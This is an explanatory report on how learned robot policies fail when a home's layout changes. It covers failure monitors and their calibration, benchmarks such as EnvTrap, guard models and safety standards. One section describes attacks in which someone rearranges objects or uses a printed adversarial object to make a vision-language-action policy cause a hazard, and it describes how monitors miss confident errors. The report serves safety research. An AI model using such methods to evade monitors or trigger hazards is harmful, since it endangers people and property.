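A robot that reaches for a mug that is no longer there will do less harm if it notices than if it carries on. A robot with a map can compare it with the room, but a policy that receives only current images and an instruction has no stored layout to compare them with. Developers therefore look for signs of failure in the policy's internal activity, its planned movements or the progress of the task. Each method produces a score, and the robot raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold helps the robot catch more failures, and catch them sooner, but causes more false alarms.

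### Distance from familiar situations

When a policy processes an image, its network converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. A monitor can store the features from past rollouts and measure how far the current ones are from them. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, tested several monitors that use the score

s = d(e, E_succ) − d(e, E_fail)

where e is the current features, d is a distance, and E_succ and E_fail are the stored features from successful and failed rollouts. If the current features are at a distance of 5 from the successes and 2 from the failures, the score is 3, which suggests trouble.

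The main weakness of this method is that an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), two simulated robots closed boxes whose sizes differed from those in training, and succeeded in 41% of attempts. Three monitors that measured distance from successful rollouts caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful attempt. In a home, such a monitor might raise an alarm over a new tablecloth. A small distance also doesn't rule out failure, because moving a mug changes only a small part of the image.

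### Disagreement between planned movements

A policy that generates its movements from random numbers can produce several different plans for the same image. If the plans differ widely, the policy may be unreliable in that situation. However, the differences can also be harmless, since a robot can often pass an obstacle on either side.

Agia's monitor detects changes in a policy's plans over time. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Each time the policy plans, the monitor samples many possible plans, measures how much they differ from the previous set over the shared moments, and adds the difference to a running total for the rollout. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful rollouts. In the box task, across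 familiar and unfamiliar boxes, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful attempts.

This method can miss a robot that is consistently wrong. In another set of tests, which included objects placed outside the range of the demonstrations, most failures were of this kind, and the monitor caught only 44% of them. A policy that has memorised the mug's old position could fail this way, because it may plan the same smooth reach to the empty spot every time. In most of its failures in changed LIBERO scenes, π0.5 competently carried out a task it had practised, so this weakness matters a good deal for layout changes.

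Sampling many plans also takes time. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) needed 1.45 seconds per step to generate and compare 256 plans, whereas a learned score took about 0.04 seconds. Gu and colleagues found that even ten samples made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. Comparing overlapping plans doesn't work for the original OpenVLA, because it plans one movement at a time.

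### Watching the task

A separate model can monitor whether the robot's task is progressing. Agia gave GPT-4o a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. With a single image instead of video, GPT-4o classified every attempt to close a box as a failure. With video, it correctly identified 91% of the successful attempts and 77% of the failures.

Agia also tried the monitors on a real robot that had to push a chair from positions outside its training data. There were ten successful and ten failed attempts:

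| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of plan | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

Combining the two monitors caught more failures because they detect different problems. In the tests where the robot's behavior was mostly consistent but wrong, adding a video model raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to knock over a glass. Newer models may be faster and more accurate. These results come from diffusion policies, which are smaller than VLA models and trained for one task.

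### Reading the policy's features

For VLA models, much of the recent work uses a probe, a small network trained to predict failure from the policy's features. Gu and colleagues trained two probes on successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, then tested them on other tasks. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four simulated settings, the better probe scored 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. The best distance method matched it on familiar tasks but scored 74% on new ones.

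A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still raise the alarm too late. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted a detection only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. They trained their probe on the part of each failed rollout before that point, so that it would learn what precedes a failure.

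The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that went off at random would score about 20% at best.

| Test | Podolinsky and colleagues' probe: familiar / new tasks | *SAFE* probe: familiar / new tasks | Feature distance: familiar / new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO with π0.5 | 75% / 48% | 76% / 35% | 86% / 40% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68% / 40% | 65% / 40% | 70% / 31% |
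| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68% / 39% | 63% / 30% | 71% / 16% |
| Real robot | 48% / 26% | 45% / 25% | 43% / 20% |

All three methods lost much of their accuracy on new tasks. On the real robot, they were at best slightly better than random alarms. The probe adds only 0.12 milliseconds per step, but its warnings on unfamiliar tasks are weak evidence. These tests changed the task rather than the layout, so they don't show how well a probe would detect a moved object.

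### Setting the threshold

Developers often choose the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that limits the rate of false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. In its simplest form, they run the robot until they have n successful rollouts and record the highest score in each. If they will accept false alarms in a share α of successful rollouts, they set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these scores, where

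k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successful rollouts and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/20, or 10%. With ten rollouts, as in the chair test, the lowest limit this method can guarantee is 1 in 11.

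Scores can also rise and fall during a normal attempt, for instance when the gripper closes on the mug. Many detectors, including the one in *FailureSpot* (2026), therefore use a threshold that changes over time. The threshold at time t is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at that time and h_t is a margin that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below α.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly and miss every failure.

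### Why the guarantee weakens when the layout changes

The ranking argument requires the new rollout to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. If all 19 calibration rollouts had the mug on the left and the new one has it on the right, the new score may be higher simply because the mug has moved. If 30% of successful rollouts now come from the new layout and the rest are as before, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100% = 37%. If every rollout comes from the new layout, the guarantee no longer limits the false-alarm rate.

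Xu and colleagues saw this happen on real robots. One robot learned to fold a red towel and was then tested on a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. Another learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels and was then tested with a green one. With thresholds set on familiar rollouts, most of the detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly all successful attempts as failures. Xu and colleagues note that these successes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

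The detectors did better when Xu and colleagues used successful rollouts from each new setting to set a separate threshold for it. But a robot in a newly rearranged kitchen doesn't have such rollouts yet, and it must work without a reliable alarm while it collects them.

Developers can instead prepare for likely changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added rollouts with extra objects, different arrangements and reworded instructions to the data for training and calibrating a probe that predicts failures. On a real arm, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. Because the arm failed so often, a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 with π0, higher than the improved probe, and 0.77 with π0-FAST. Rajaprakash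 and colleagues note that the extra rollouts do not restore the formal guarantee and may not help with changes they don't cover.

Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter method that calibrates on failures as well as successes. It accepts a threshold only if the data give strong evidence that the rate of false alarms will stay below one target and the rate of timely detections above another. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets, no threshold qualified, which is useful to know before the robot enters a home. In the other runs, both targets were met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of these accepted runs, compared with at most 21% of runs for the simpler methods. Fourteen runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and the false-alarm targets were as high as 50%.

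### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails. If it fails in a share π of attempts, and the alarm goes off in a share β of failures and a share α of successes, then the share of alarms that are real is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose the alarm goes off in 80% of failed attempts and 10% of successful ones. If the robot fails in 10% of attempts, 47% of alarms are correct. If it fails in 44%, as Helix 2.5 did in its home trial, 86% are correct. Alarms may therefore become more reliable after a rearrangement if the robot fails more often and the alarm's two rates stay the same, but an owner can't assume this because a new layout can change those rates too.

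### Stopping, looking again and asking for help

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, though the robot first has to put down anything hot or breakable. It can then take new images and try again, perhaps from another angle. Retrying helps if glare or a passing person caused the problem, but is less likely to help if the policy has memorised a mug's position.

After an alarm, another program can redirect the arm. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot paused, moved its gripper or wrist camera towards the target, and then the policy resumed control. A gripper that would have missed a toy mushroom picked it up, and one that would have dropped a bowl in the wrong compartment put it in the right one. These are selected examples, without success rates. The method could still help with moved objects, because π0.5 can often correct a reach that is nearly right. If another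 program brought the gripper close to the mug, the policy might be able to pick it up.

The right response also depends on the type of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe predicts which of ten types is coming, such as a missed grasp. They suggest that developers use the riskiest of its three most likely predictions to decide whether the robot should stop, retry or hand over to a person. On the real robot, however, the probe's top prediction for an unfamiliar task was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common type.

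If the robot can't find the mug, it can ask the owner, who may know where it is. This takes little effort when somebody is at home and the question is specific. "Where is the blue mug?" is much easier to answer than a message that a score has exceeded its threshold. But none of these monitors identifies what has changed, so a separate program would have to generate the question.

The robot can also hand over to a remote operator, as 1X plans for its NEO. Suppose a robot attempts ten chores a day and would fail at four without help. Each day, the alarm above would trigger about 3.8 calls, 0.6 of them unnecessary, and miss 0.8 failures. At five minutes per call, one operator could handle the calls from about 25 robots in an eight-hour shift, if the calls were spread evenly. They would probably cluster in the evening, since many households want the dishes done after dinner.

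An operator also needs time to connect and understand the scene. In the chair test, the alarm alone took nearly ten seconds, so remote help suits a stuck robot better than one about to drop a plate. Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using human corrections to retrain both the policy and the alarm, which would make later handovers less likely.

### Practice in the new layout

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026), Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues tested how much a robot can learn from one demonstration and its own practice. They first trained π0.5 on the demonstration by behaviour cloning, then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrects its actions. The only feedback was success or failure. Because successes were rare at first, they repeated the successful attempts more often in training.

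On ten simulated tasks, π0.5 never succeeded before the demonstration, but it averaged 34% success after it and 91% after practice. A real two-armed robot improved from 40% to 67% at sorting two blocks and from 27% to 80% at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate, with 15 attempts per test. Practice for the second task took five to six hours. In a home, the robot or a person would also have to put everything back after each attempt.

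The corrections did not carry over when two objects swapped places. The average success rate on five tasks fell from 89% in the original layout to 0% after the swap. The robot had practised only in the original layout, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning cannot teach it the swapped one. With a new demonstration and a few hours of practice, a robot might well learn the swapped layout, but the test gives no reason to expect that it would then succeed in another.

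When Kowshik and colleagues gradually widened the range of starting positions during practice, the robot handled smaller changes better. In tests where objects moved by up to 20 cm, it closed most of the gap with a policy trained on 50 demonstrations, without needing additional demonstrations. However, success still declined as the range widened, and the robot didn't learn movements that were too different from those it could already make. A swap can require such movements.

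### Learning where attempts break down

A robot can learn from demonstrations what works, but not how far it can depart from them before it fails. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, look for that limit in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's workspace. They began with 50 real demonstrations per task and generated 1,000 simulated ones from five real recordings. The policy then made many attempts in the digital twin, with 128 copies running at once.

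A program divided each failed attempt into stages, such as grasping the block and placing it on a coaster. It gave partial credit to the stages the robot had completed and none to the stage where it failed. Training moved the policy towards actions with high credit and away from those with low credit. The partial credit is meant to keep a robot from unlearning a good grasp because it later dropped the block. The program correctly identified the stage where recovery became impossible in 78% of 192 failed attempts, compared with 52% for always choosing the most common stage.

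The researchers tested the policy on three real tasks, with 90 attempts in familiar conditions and 90 in new ones. These are the results for π0.5:

| Training | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 68% | 52% |
| 100 real demonstrations | 79% | 54% |
| 50 real demonstrations, simulation and standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 81% | 68% |
| 50 real demonstrations, simulation and credit by stage | 84% | 72% |

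Practice in simulation helped considerably in the new conditions, while another 50 real demonstrations hardly helped. The four-point advantage of stage-by-stage credit over PPO is less certain, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance in 90 attempts. The new conditions combined a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side and random object positions, so the results don't show how much of the gain relates to layout.

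In a home, the digital twin is the main obstacle because it needs a simulated model of every object, and somebody has to define the stages of each task by hand. Systems such as HomeBody could reduce this work by building the twin from the robot's own recordings, but the robot would need a new twin after each major rearrangement.

### Forgetting and memorising again

Training on new data can erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Chen, Cao and Shou kept the real demonstrations in the training data throughout practice. Without these demonstrations, success in new conditions fell by 10% to 13%.

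Other losses have been much larger. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on the POPE test after researchers trained it only on robot movements. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so even guessing should score far above zero. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have been able to recognise objects. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary image questions into the training did not prevent the decline. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes such mixing as the most common effective remedy, but notes that finding the right proportions takes many training runs and real-world tests.

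Two papers from March 2026 are more optimistic. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* argues that VLA models retain earlier tasks well when they learn new ones in sequence. *Simple Recipe Works* found little forgetting when VLA models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. It attributes this to several factors working together, including the large pretrained model and the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep a policy close to its starting point. Removing any one of the factors caused forgetting to return.

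These findings are compatible, because a model can lose the ability to answer questions about pictures and still be able to put a bowl on a plate. The training methods also differ, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting is milder with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. But none of these results shows whether a robot tuned to one home still works in others, or in the same home after the owner moves the furniture back.

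A robot can avoid forgetting what it learned before and still memorise the new layout. Kowshik and colleagues froze π0.5 during practice, and the adapted robot kept most of its tolerance for new colours and reworded instructions, but it failed every time two objects swapped places. If an owner responds to a moved mug by recording fifty demonstrations with the mug in its new position, the robot may replace one memorised position with another.

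Keeping the old demonstrations would make this less likely, because each rearrangement would add another layout to the training data, but this works only if the robot can see the difference between layouts. If the owner has moved the mugs from one closed cupboard to another, the kitchen looks the same in both sets of demonstrations, and the old ones train the robot to open the wrong door. For objects behind doors, the robot needs a way to identify which demonstrations are out of date.

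## Whether learned regularities make a robot predictable and safe

Calling a robot "predictable" can mean that it repeats itself, that an onlooker can foresee its movements, or that somebody can foresee when it will fail. A robot can have one of these qualities without the others. If a robot that has memorised a kitchen's layout reaches to the left of the sink every morning, the people there soon learn where its arm will go and can keep out of the way. This does not mean they can foresee when it will fail.

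### Repetition, readable movements and foreseeable failures

A robot is repeatable if it does the same thing each time it is in the same situation, whether or not that is the right thing to do. A policy that has memorised a position may make the same movement after the situation has changed, as the LIBERO-PRO arm did when it closed its gripper where the salad dressing used to be.

Whether an onlooker can foresee a robot's movement depends on what the onlooker knows. The roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues defined predictability for observers who know the robot's goal and legibility for those who don't. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, typically the shortest or most efficient path, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly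 work it out from the movement. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) expresses predictability as P(ξ | g) and legibility as P(g | ξ), where ξ is the path and g is the goal.

The usual score for legibility is

∫ P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where g* is the true goal, ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Suppose a mug and a glass stand next to each other and the robot reaches straight for the mug. The observer can't tell which object it wants for the first 80% of the movement and is certain after that. With equal weights, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If the arm instead swings out towards the mug's side, so that the observer is certain after 20% of the movement, the score is 0.9. The curved path is longer and less predictable, but easier to read.

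Both definitions assume that the robot is moving toward its goal. Suppose the owner asks for the mug, which is now on the right, but the arm reaches left, where somebody has put a glass. An onlooker who heard the request won't expect this movement. An onlooker who didn't hear it will correctly predict that the arm will pick up the glass, but will wrongly conclude that somebody asked for one.

Living with a robot may make its movements a little easier to predict. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) cites a study in which people familiar with a robot arm's motion found it easier to predict, although this depended on how natural the motion was. However, an owner who has seen the robot reach left for a mug a hundred times can't tell from those reaches whether it learned to go to the mug or to go left. The training data had the same ambiguity. Most people would assume that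 the robot goes to the mug.

People can foresee a robot's failures only if they know which changes affect its performance. The items that π0.5 could move in LIBERO-PRO's position test were very consistent, but nobody could have listed them without running the test. A policy with memorised positions can therefore be highly repeatable and still fail unexpectedly.

Memorising a fixed layout does not always make a robot unsafe, because people who know what it has memorised can plan around it. An old factory arm, for example, may weld at one fixed point whether or not a part is there. Everyone who works there knows this, so they fence off the arm and use a clamp to hold the part at that point.

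### The case for a fixed layout

The factory arm suggests a serious argument for robots that rely on fixed layouts. If a robot works in only one layout, its developers can test it thoroughly there, write down what it depends on and prevent it from running anywhere else. Such a robot could be safer than a more capable one whose limits nobody knows.

Testing a robot takes much less time when the layout is fixed. If a robot completes 300 independent attempts without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would complete all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a minute per attempt, this takes five hours. If ten objects can each be in any of three places, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 layouts, and testing each one as thoroughly would take about 34 years.

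Developers can save time by drawing a new layout at random for each of the 300 attempts, but the result then applies only to the robot's average performance across layouts. If the robot always fails in a layout that comes up once in 200 draws, the test has a 22% chance of never including it. The random layouts also have to vary as much as those in the home, and developers rarely know how much that is.

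Suppose a narrow robot fails in 0.1% of attempts when everything is in place, and does not start on the 30% of days when something is out of place. A more general robot starts every day but fails in 5% of attempts. With one attempt a day, the narrow robot fails about once in four years and the general one about 18 times a year. For carrying boiling water, many people would choose the narrow robot and do the job themselves on the days it does not start.

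Workplaces can come close to these conditions. The 2026 working draft of a general robot safety standard from ISO, the international standards organisation, describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access, whereas people of any age or ability may use service robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on an American standard that covers the responsibilities, during daily operation, of organisations that use mobile robots in manufacturing. A factory can therefore make somebody responsible for keeping the floor as the robot needs it.

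In a home, nobody has the job of keeping the layout fixed. Residents move things all day, visitors don't know the rules about where things go, and a toddler can't follow them. Some fixtures, such as a built-in dishwasher, stay in place anyway, and a household could fix a few other things in place, for example by screwing a rack to the wall. The argument that learned regularities make a robot predictable and safe holds up well for a robot that needs only these fixed items.

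The case that learned regularities make a robot predictable and safe gets weaker as the robot depends on more conditions. If it depends on ten conditions and each holds on 98% of days, independently of the others, all ten hold on 82% of days. With fifty conditions, the figure is 36%. A robot that refused to work whenever a condition failed would then be idle on nearly two days in three, and its owner would be tempted to switch that check off.

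Unlike Horswill with Polly, the developers of a learned policy have no list of the conditions it depends on, so they don't know which ones to enforce. Extensive testing in one unchanged kitchen would not reveal them, because everything the policy might depend on would be the same in every test.

### A hot pan and a missing trivet

Suppose a robot has learned from fifty demonstrations to take a frying pan off the hob and put it on a trivet, which always stood to the left of the hob. One evening somebody takes the trivet to the dining table and leaves a plastic chopping board in its place. When the food is cooked, the owner gives the usual instruction, and the robot could respond like this:

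1. The camera image shows the usual hob and the usual pan, and the robot starts as it always does.
2. The arm grips the pan and lifts it. This works as well as ever, because neither the pan nor the hob has moved.
3. The arm carries the pan smoothly to the trivet's usual place, and no failure detector raises an alarm.
4. The gripper opens at the height of the trivet. If the trivet was 3 cm tall and the board is 1 cm thick, the pan drops 2 cm and hot oil may splash out.
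5. The arm withdraws and the robot drives off. The board starts to melt when the robot is already in another room.

The arm never moves unusually fast, presses hard on anything or touches a person. Someone watching from the doorway would see a robot doing its job smoothly.

Damage occurs only if several things go wrong on the same evening. Suppose the trivet is missing on 5% of evenings, the arm goes to the old place in 70% of those cases, heat would damage whatever is there in half of them, and nobody intervenes in half of the cases that remain. The probability of damage is then 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.9% per evening. A household that cooks every evening would have a damaged surface about three times a year.

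The last good moment to prevent the accident is just before the gripper opens. A separate program could then check whether the surface under the pan can take the heat. This check works wherever the trivet is because it doesn't rely on a remembered position. If the surface fails the check, the robot can put the pan back on the hob and turn off the heat.

### Stopping, searching and acting in the wrong place

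With the trivet gone, the robot might also have stopped before lifting the pan, or searched the kitchen for the trivet. Stopping is usually harmless and delays the owner by a minute. Searching wastes time and battery charge, but putting the pan down where the trivet used to be can start a fire.

A success rate does not distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones. Suppose one robot fails in 20% of its attempts but only ever stops, while another fails in 10% and does damage in a tenth of those failures. At one chore a day, the first stops 73 times a year, while the second fails half as often but does damage about four times a year.

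Trials in homes have not produced separate counts of safety stops and other failures. Figure's count for Helix 2.5, for example, combines them. The best hint comes from earlier tests, in which π0.5 carried out a familiar task in 69% of rollouts after the scene or instruction changed, so confident mistakes may be common.

Some evidence on harm comes from planning tests in simulated homes. In *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025), a plan had to finish the chore and meet safety conditions, such as leaving the toaster switched off. Some of the homes contained surprises, such as bread that was already in the toaster when the agent had to make toast.

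When GPT-4.1-Mini wrote each plan in one go, it completed 10% of 100 tasks and met the safety conditions in 8%. Only 13% of its plans ran at all, so most failures would have been harmless. When it planned one step at a time, with feedback from the simulator and a stronger model, it completed 54% and was safe in 38%. Better planning helped overall, but it also let the agent get far enough to do damage, and the gap between completing tasks and completing them safely grew from 2 percentage points to 16. Removing the written safety guidelines from the prompt lowered the safety rate from 38% to 28%, but the completion rate only from 54% to 51%. GPT-4.1-Mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better on both completion and safety.

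*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests hazards that arise from the layout itself, using simulated scenes in sets of three. In the safe scene, the robot's usual action completes the task. In the trap scene, the same objects are rearranged so that this action becomes dangerous. For example, the object the robot has to remove from a desk might now be supporting something heavy. The control scene is rearranged just as visibly but harmlessly, with the heavy object beside the one the robot has to remove instead of on top of it.

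| System | Safe scene: task done without hazard | Trap scene: hazard | Control scene: hazard | Identical actions in safe and trap scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81% | 80% | 1% | 84% |
| π0 | 96% | 93% | 0% | 90% |
| RT-2 | 84% | 81% | 1% | 86% |
| ACT | 86% | 84% | 1% | 87% |
| RDT | 89% | 79% | 0% | 83% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86% | 81% | 1% | 89% |
| DreamZero | 80% | 86% | 0% | 84% |

The control scenes rule out the explanation that any unfamiliar arrangement confuses the robots. The robots mostly did what they always do, and this was dangerous only in the trap scenes. π0 was the most competent system in the safe scenes and caused the most accidents in the trap scenes, perhaps because a robot that fumbles its grasp can't pull anything down.

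All seven systems identified the right object in every scene, so these failures differ from reaching for a mug where it used to be. A robot that no longer relied on memorised positions could still cause such accidents. A sample of 30 people distinguished hazardous scenes from harmless ones with 95.7% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds.

The hazard rates do not measure how often a home robot would cause an accident, because Liu and colleagues kept only trap scenes in which the usual action sets off the hazard. Nobody has counted how often such arrangements occur by chance. The arrangements are at least believable, since the team kept a scene only if all five volunteers who reviewed it found it plausible.

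### Limits that do not depend on the layout

Some protections don't depend on knowing where things are. If a separate controller limits the arm's speed and force, those limits apply whether or not the policy is right.

Speed matters most because the energy of a moving arm, ½mv², rises with the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 3 kg has 1.5 joules at one metre a second and about 0.09 joules, one sixteenth as much, at a quarter of that speed. A slow robot also needs less room to stop. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels 16 cm before stopping from half a metre a second, but less than 7 cm from a quarter of a metre a second. Moving slowly does make every chore take longer.

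Collision sensing stops the robot's arm when it meets unexpected resistance, for example from a chair that somebody has moved into its path. It works only after contact, which is good enough for a person's forearm if the robot's arm is slow and soft, but a wine glass may already be falling by the time the robot stops. Sensors that detect obstacles from a distance let the robot react earlier, though glass and mirrors can cause errors in some of them.

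Forbidden zones can fail when the layout changes. A zone at the top of the stairs is reliable as long as the robot knows its own position, because stairs don't move. A zone around a baby's cot works only while the cot stays where it was mapped. If the parents move the cot to another room, the robot avoids the empty corner and may drive right up to the baby. For anything movable, the robot has to recognise the object and keep its distance from wherever it is now.

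Even stopping is not safe for every robot. In a talk reported in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, explained that some robots stay upright without power, while others, including two-legged humanoids, have to balance continuously and can fall if the power fails. An ISO group is writing a safety standard for such robots and aims to publish it around May 2028, but the standard covers industrial robots.

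A robot with all these limits could still put a hot pan on a plastic board. Among the seven kinds of hazard in *EnvTrap*, slower movement and collision sensing might help prevent collisions and falling objects when the arm moves too fast. They would not stop the robot from microwaving unsuitable materials or gently removing something that holds up another object. Limits on force and speed mainly protect people from the robot's body, but preventing harm from the objects it handles requires some judgement about consequences.

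A robot can also reduce harm by how it behaves when it is unsure. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's movements and fallback behaviour become more predictable as its uncertainty rises, and that it give way or ask when its motion can't make its intention clear. This is sensible advice for a robot that can tell when it is unsure, but a policy that has memorised the trivet's place may show no uncertainty.

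### Rearranging a room on purpose

A person can also create a dangerous arrangement deliberately. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which someone moves objects already in the room before the robot starts work. The attacker has no access to the robot's software, sensors or instructions. In a home, any guest, cleaner or flatmate could therefore do this, and the result might be hard to tell from an accident.

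A low accident rate in ordinary use is little evidence that a robot is secure against deliberate misuse. Suppose a dangerous arrangement occurs by chance on one day in a thousand, and the robot sets off the hazard 80% of the time. The household would have an accident about once every three and a half years. Somebody who knows about the weakness could set up the arrangement today and have an 80% chance of causing an accident.

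The weakness also appears on physical robots. Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0 on three kinds of task, running each model 60 times in each type of scene. Both models often caused the hazard in the trap scenes and almost never did in the control scenes.

Other attacks use specially made objects. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes an object with a printed surface designed to mislead a policy that steers by camera. On a real robot reaching for a soup can or a cube, the attack still worked in 50% to 60% of attempts when the object was moving or when other things hid 40% to 70% of it. Making such an object takes technical skill, and using it leaves a strange object in the room as evidence, whereas moving a chopping board requires no skill or equipment.

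As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to act as a guard. It receives the current image and the action the robot is about to take, and predicts whether the result will be hazardous. If so, the system blocks the action and plans again. They compared it with three methods that used the same amount of computing:

| Defence | Reduction in hazard rate | Success in safe scenes |
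|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | 47 points | 79% |
| Self-critique | 56 points | 81% |
| Ranking possible actions by looking ahead | 60 points | 81% |
| Trained guard | 76 points | 82% |

The guard cut the hazard rates of the five action policies to between 4% and 10%. The rates were slightly higher, at 6% to 11%, in scenes based on templates that the guard had not seen in training. On physical robots, with three models and all seven kinds of task, the guard reduced the hazard rate by 63 percentage points. Each check took about 0.16 seconds, so the guard needn't slow the robot much.

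With the guard, π0's success rate in the safe scenes fell from 96% to 86%, probably because the guard blocked some harmless actions. Training the guard reduced hazards. On the same two policies, the hazard rate was 7% with the trained guard and 20% with the same model given only a safety prompt. Training a policy on safe behaviour without any guard worked worst, with hazards in 49% of trap scenes and success in only 38% of safe ones.

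Such a guard would help against accidents as well as attacks, and could save the chopping board. But the guard has learned only seven types of hazard, so an attacker can look for one it hasn't learned. Even at a hazard rate of 4%, an attacker who keeps trying would succeed about once in 25 attempts.

### Safety standards and the law

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, which include robots that fetch and carry things at home. Manufacturers who follow it assess risks such as navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot, according to *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI. The robot must use sensors to keep within a permitted space, stop safely when it senses an obstacle and observe a maximum speed. The standard is voluntary, though a court could use it as a benchmark after an accident. A companion document,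 BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, describes test methods, including some for the reliability of a robot's autonomous decisions.

The current edition, from 2014, applies when owners use the robot as intended or in conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, according to ISO's summary (ISO, 2014). A missing trivet is surely foreseeable. In June 2026, ISO listed a second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. It will replace the first when it is published.

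An earlier draft of the revision (ISO, 2024) keeps sections on autonomous decisions, navigation, and limits on space, speed and force. It adds a section on cyber security, with headings on data protection, access rights and stable operation. None of these clearly covers the case where a person moves a chopping board. The 2014 edition also covers pets and property where appropriate, whereas the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety". The draft leaves most cleaning robots to other standards, so it would not apply to an ordinary robot vacuum with an outdated map.

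The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will be binding from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It may not cover every home robot, since EU law treats some household appliances separately.

Under the regulation, the control system of a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This requirement is close to the argument for restricted settings. However, the robot with the hot pan would comply, because putting the pan down is its task and the counter is within its space. The manufacturer would also have to rely on a broader rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

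The regulation also prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes during a learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. A robot that practises in a rearranged kitchen and memorises the new layout might make such a change. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". It is unclear whether moving the furniture would count as such an attempt, but the publication of *EnvTrap* would make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

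According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the machines that an independent body must assess include those in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. A robot may fall outside this category if a conventional controller limits its force and the learned policy only moves mugs. That gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety limits separate from the policy.

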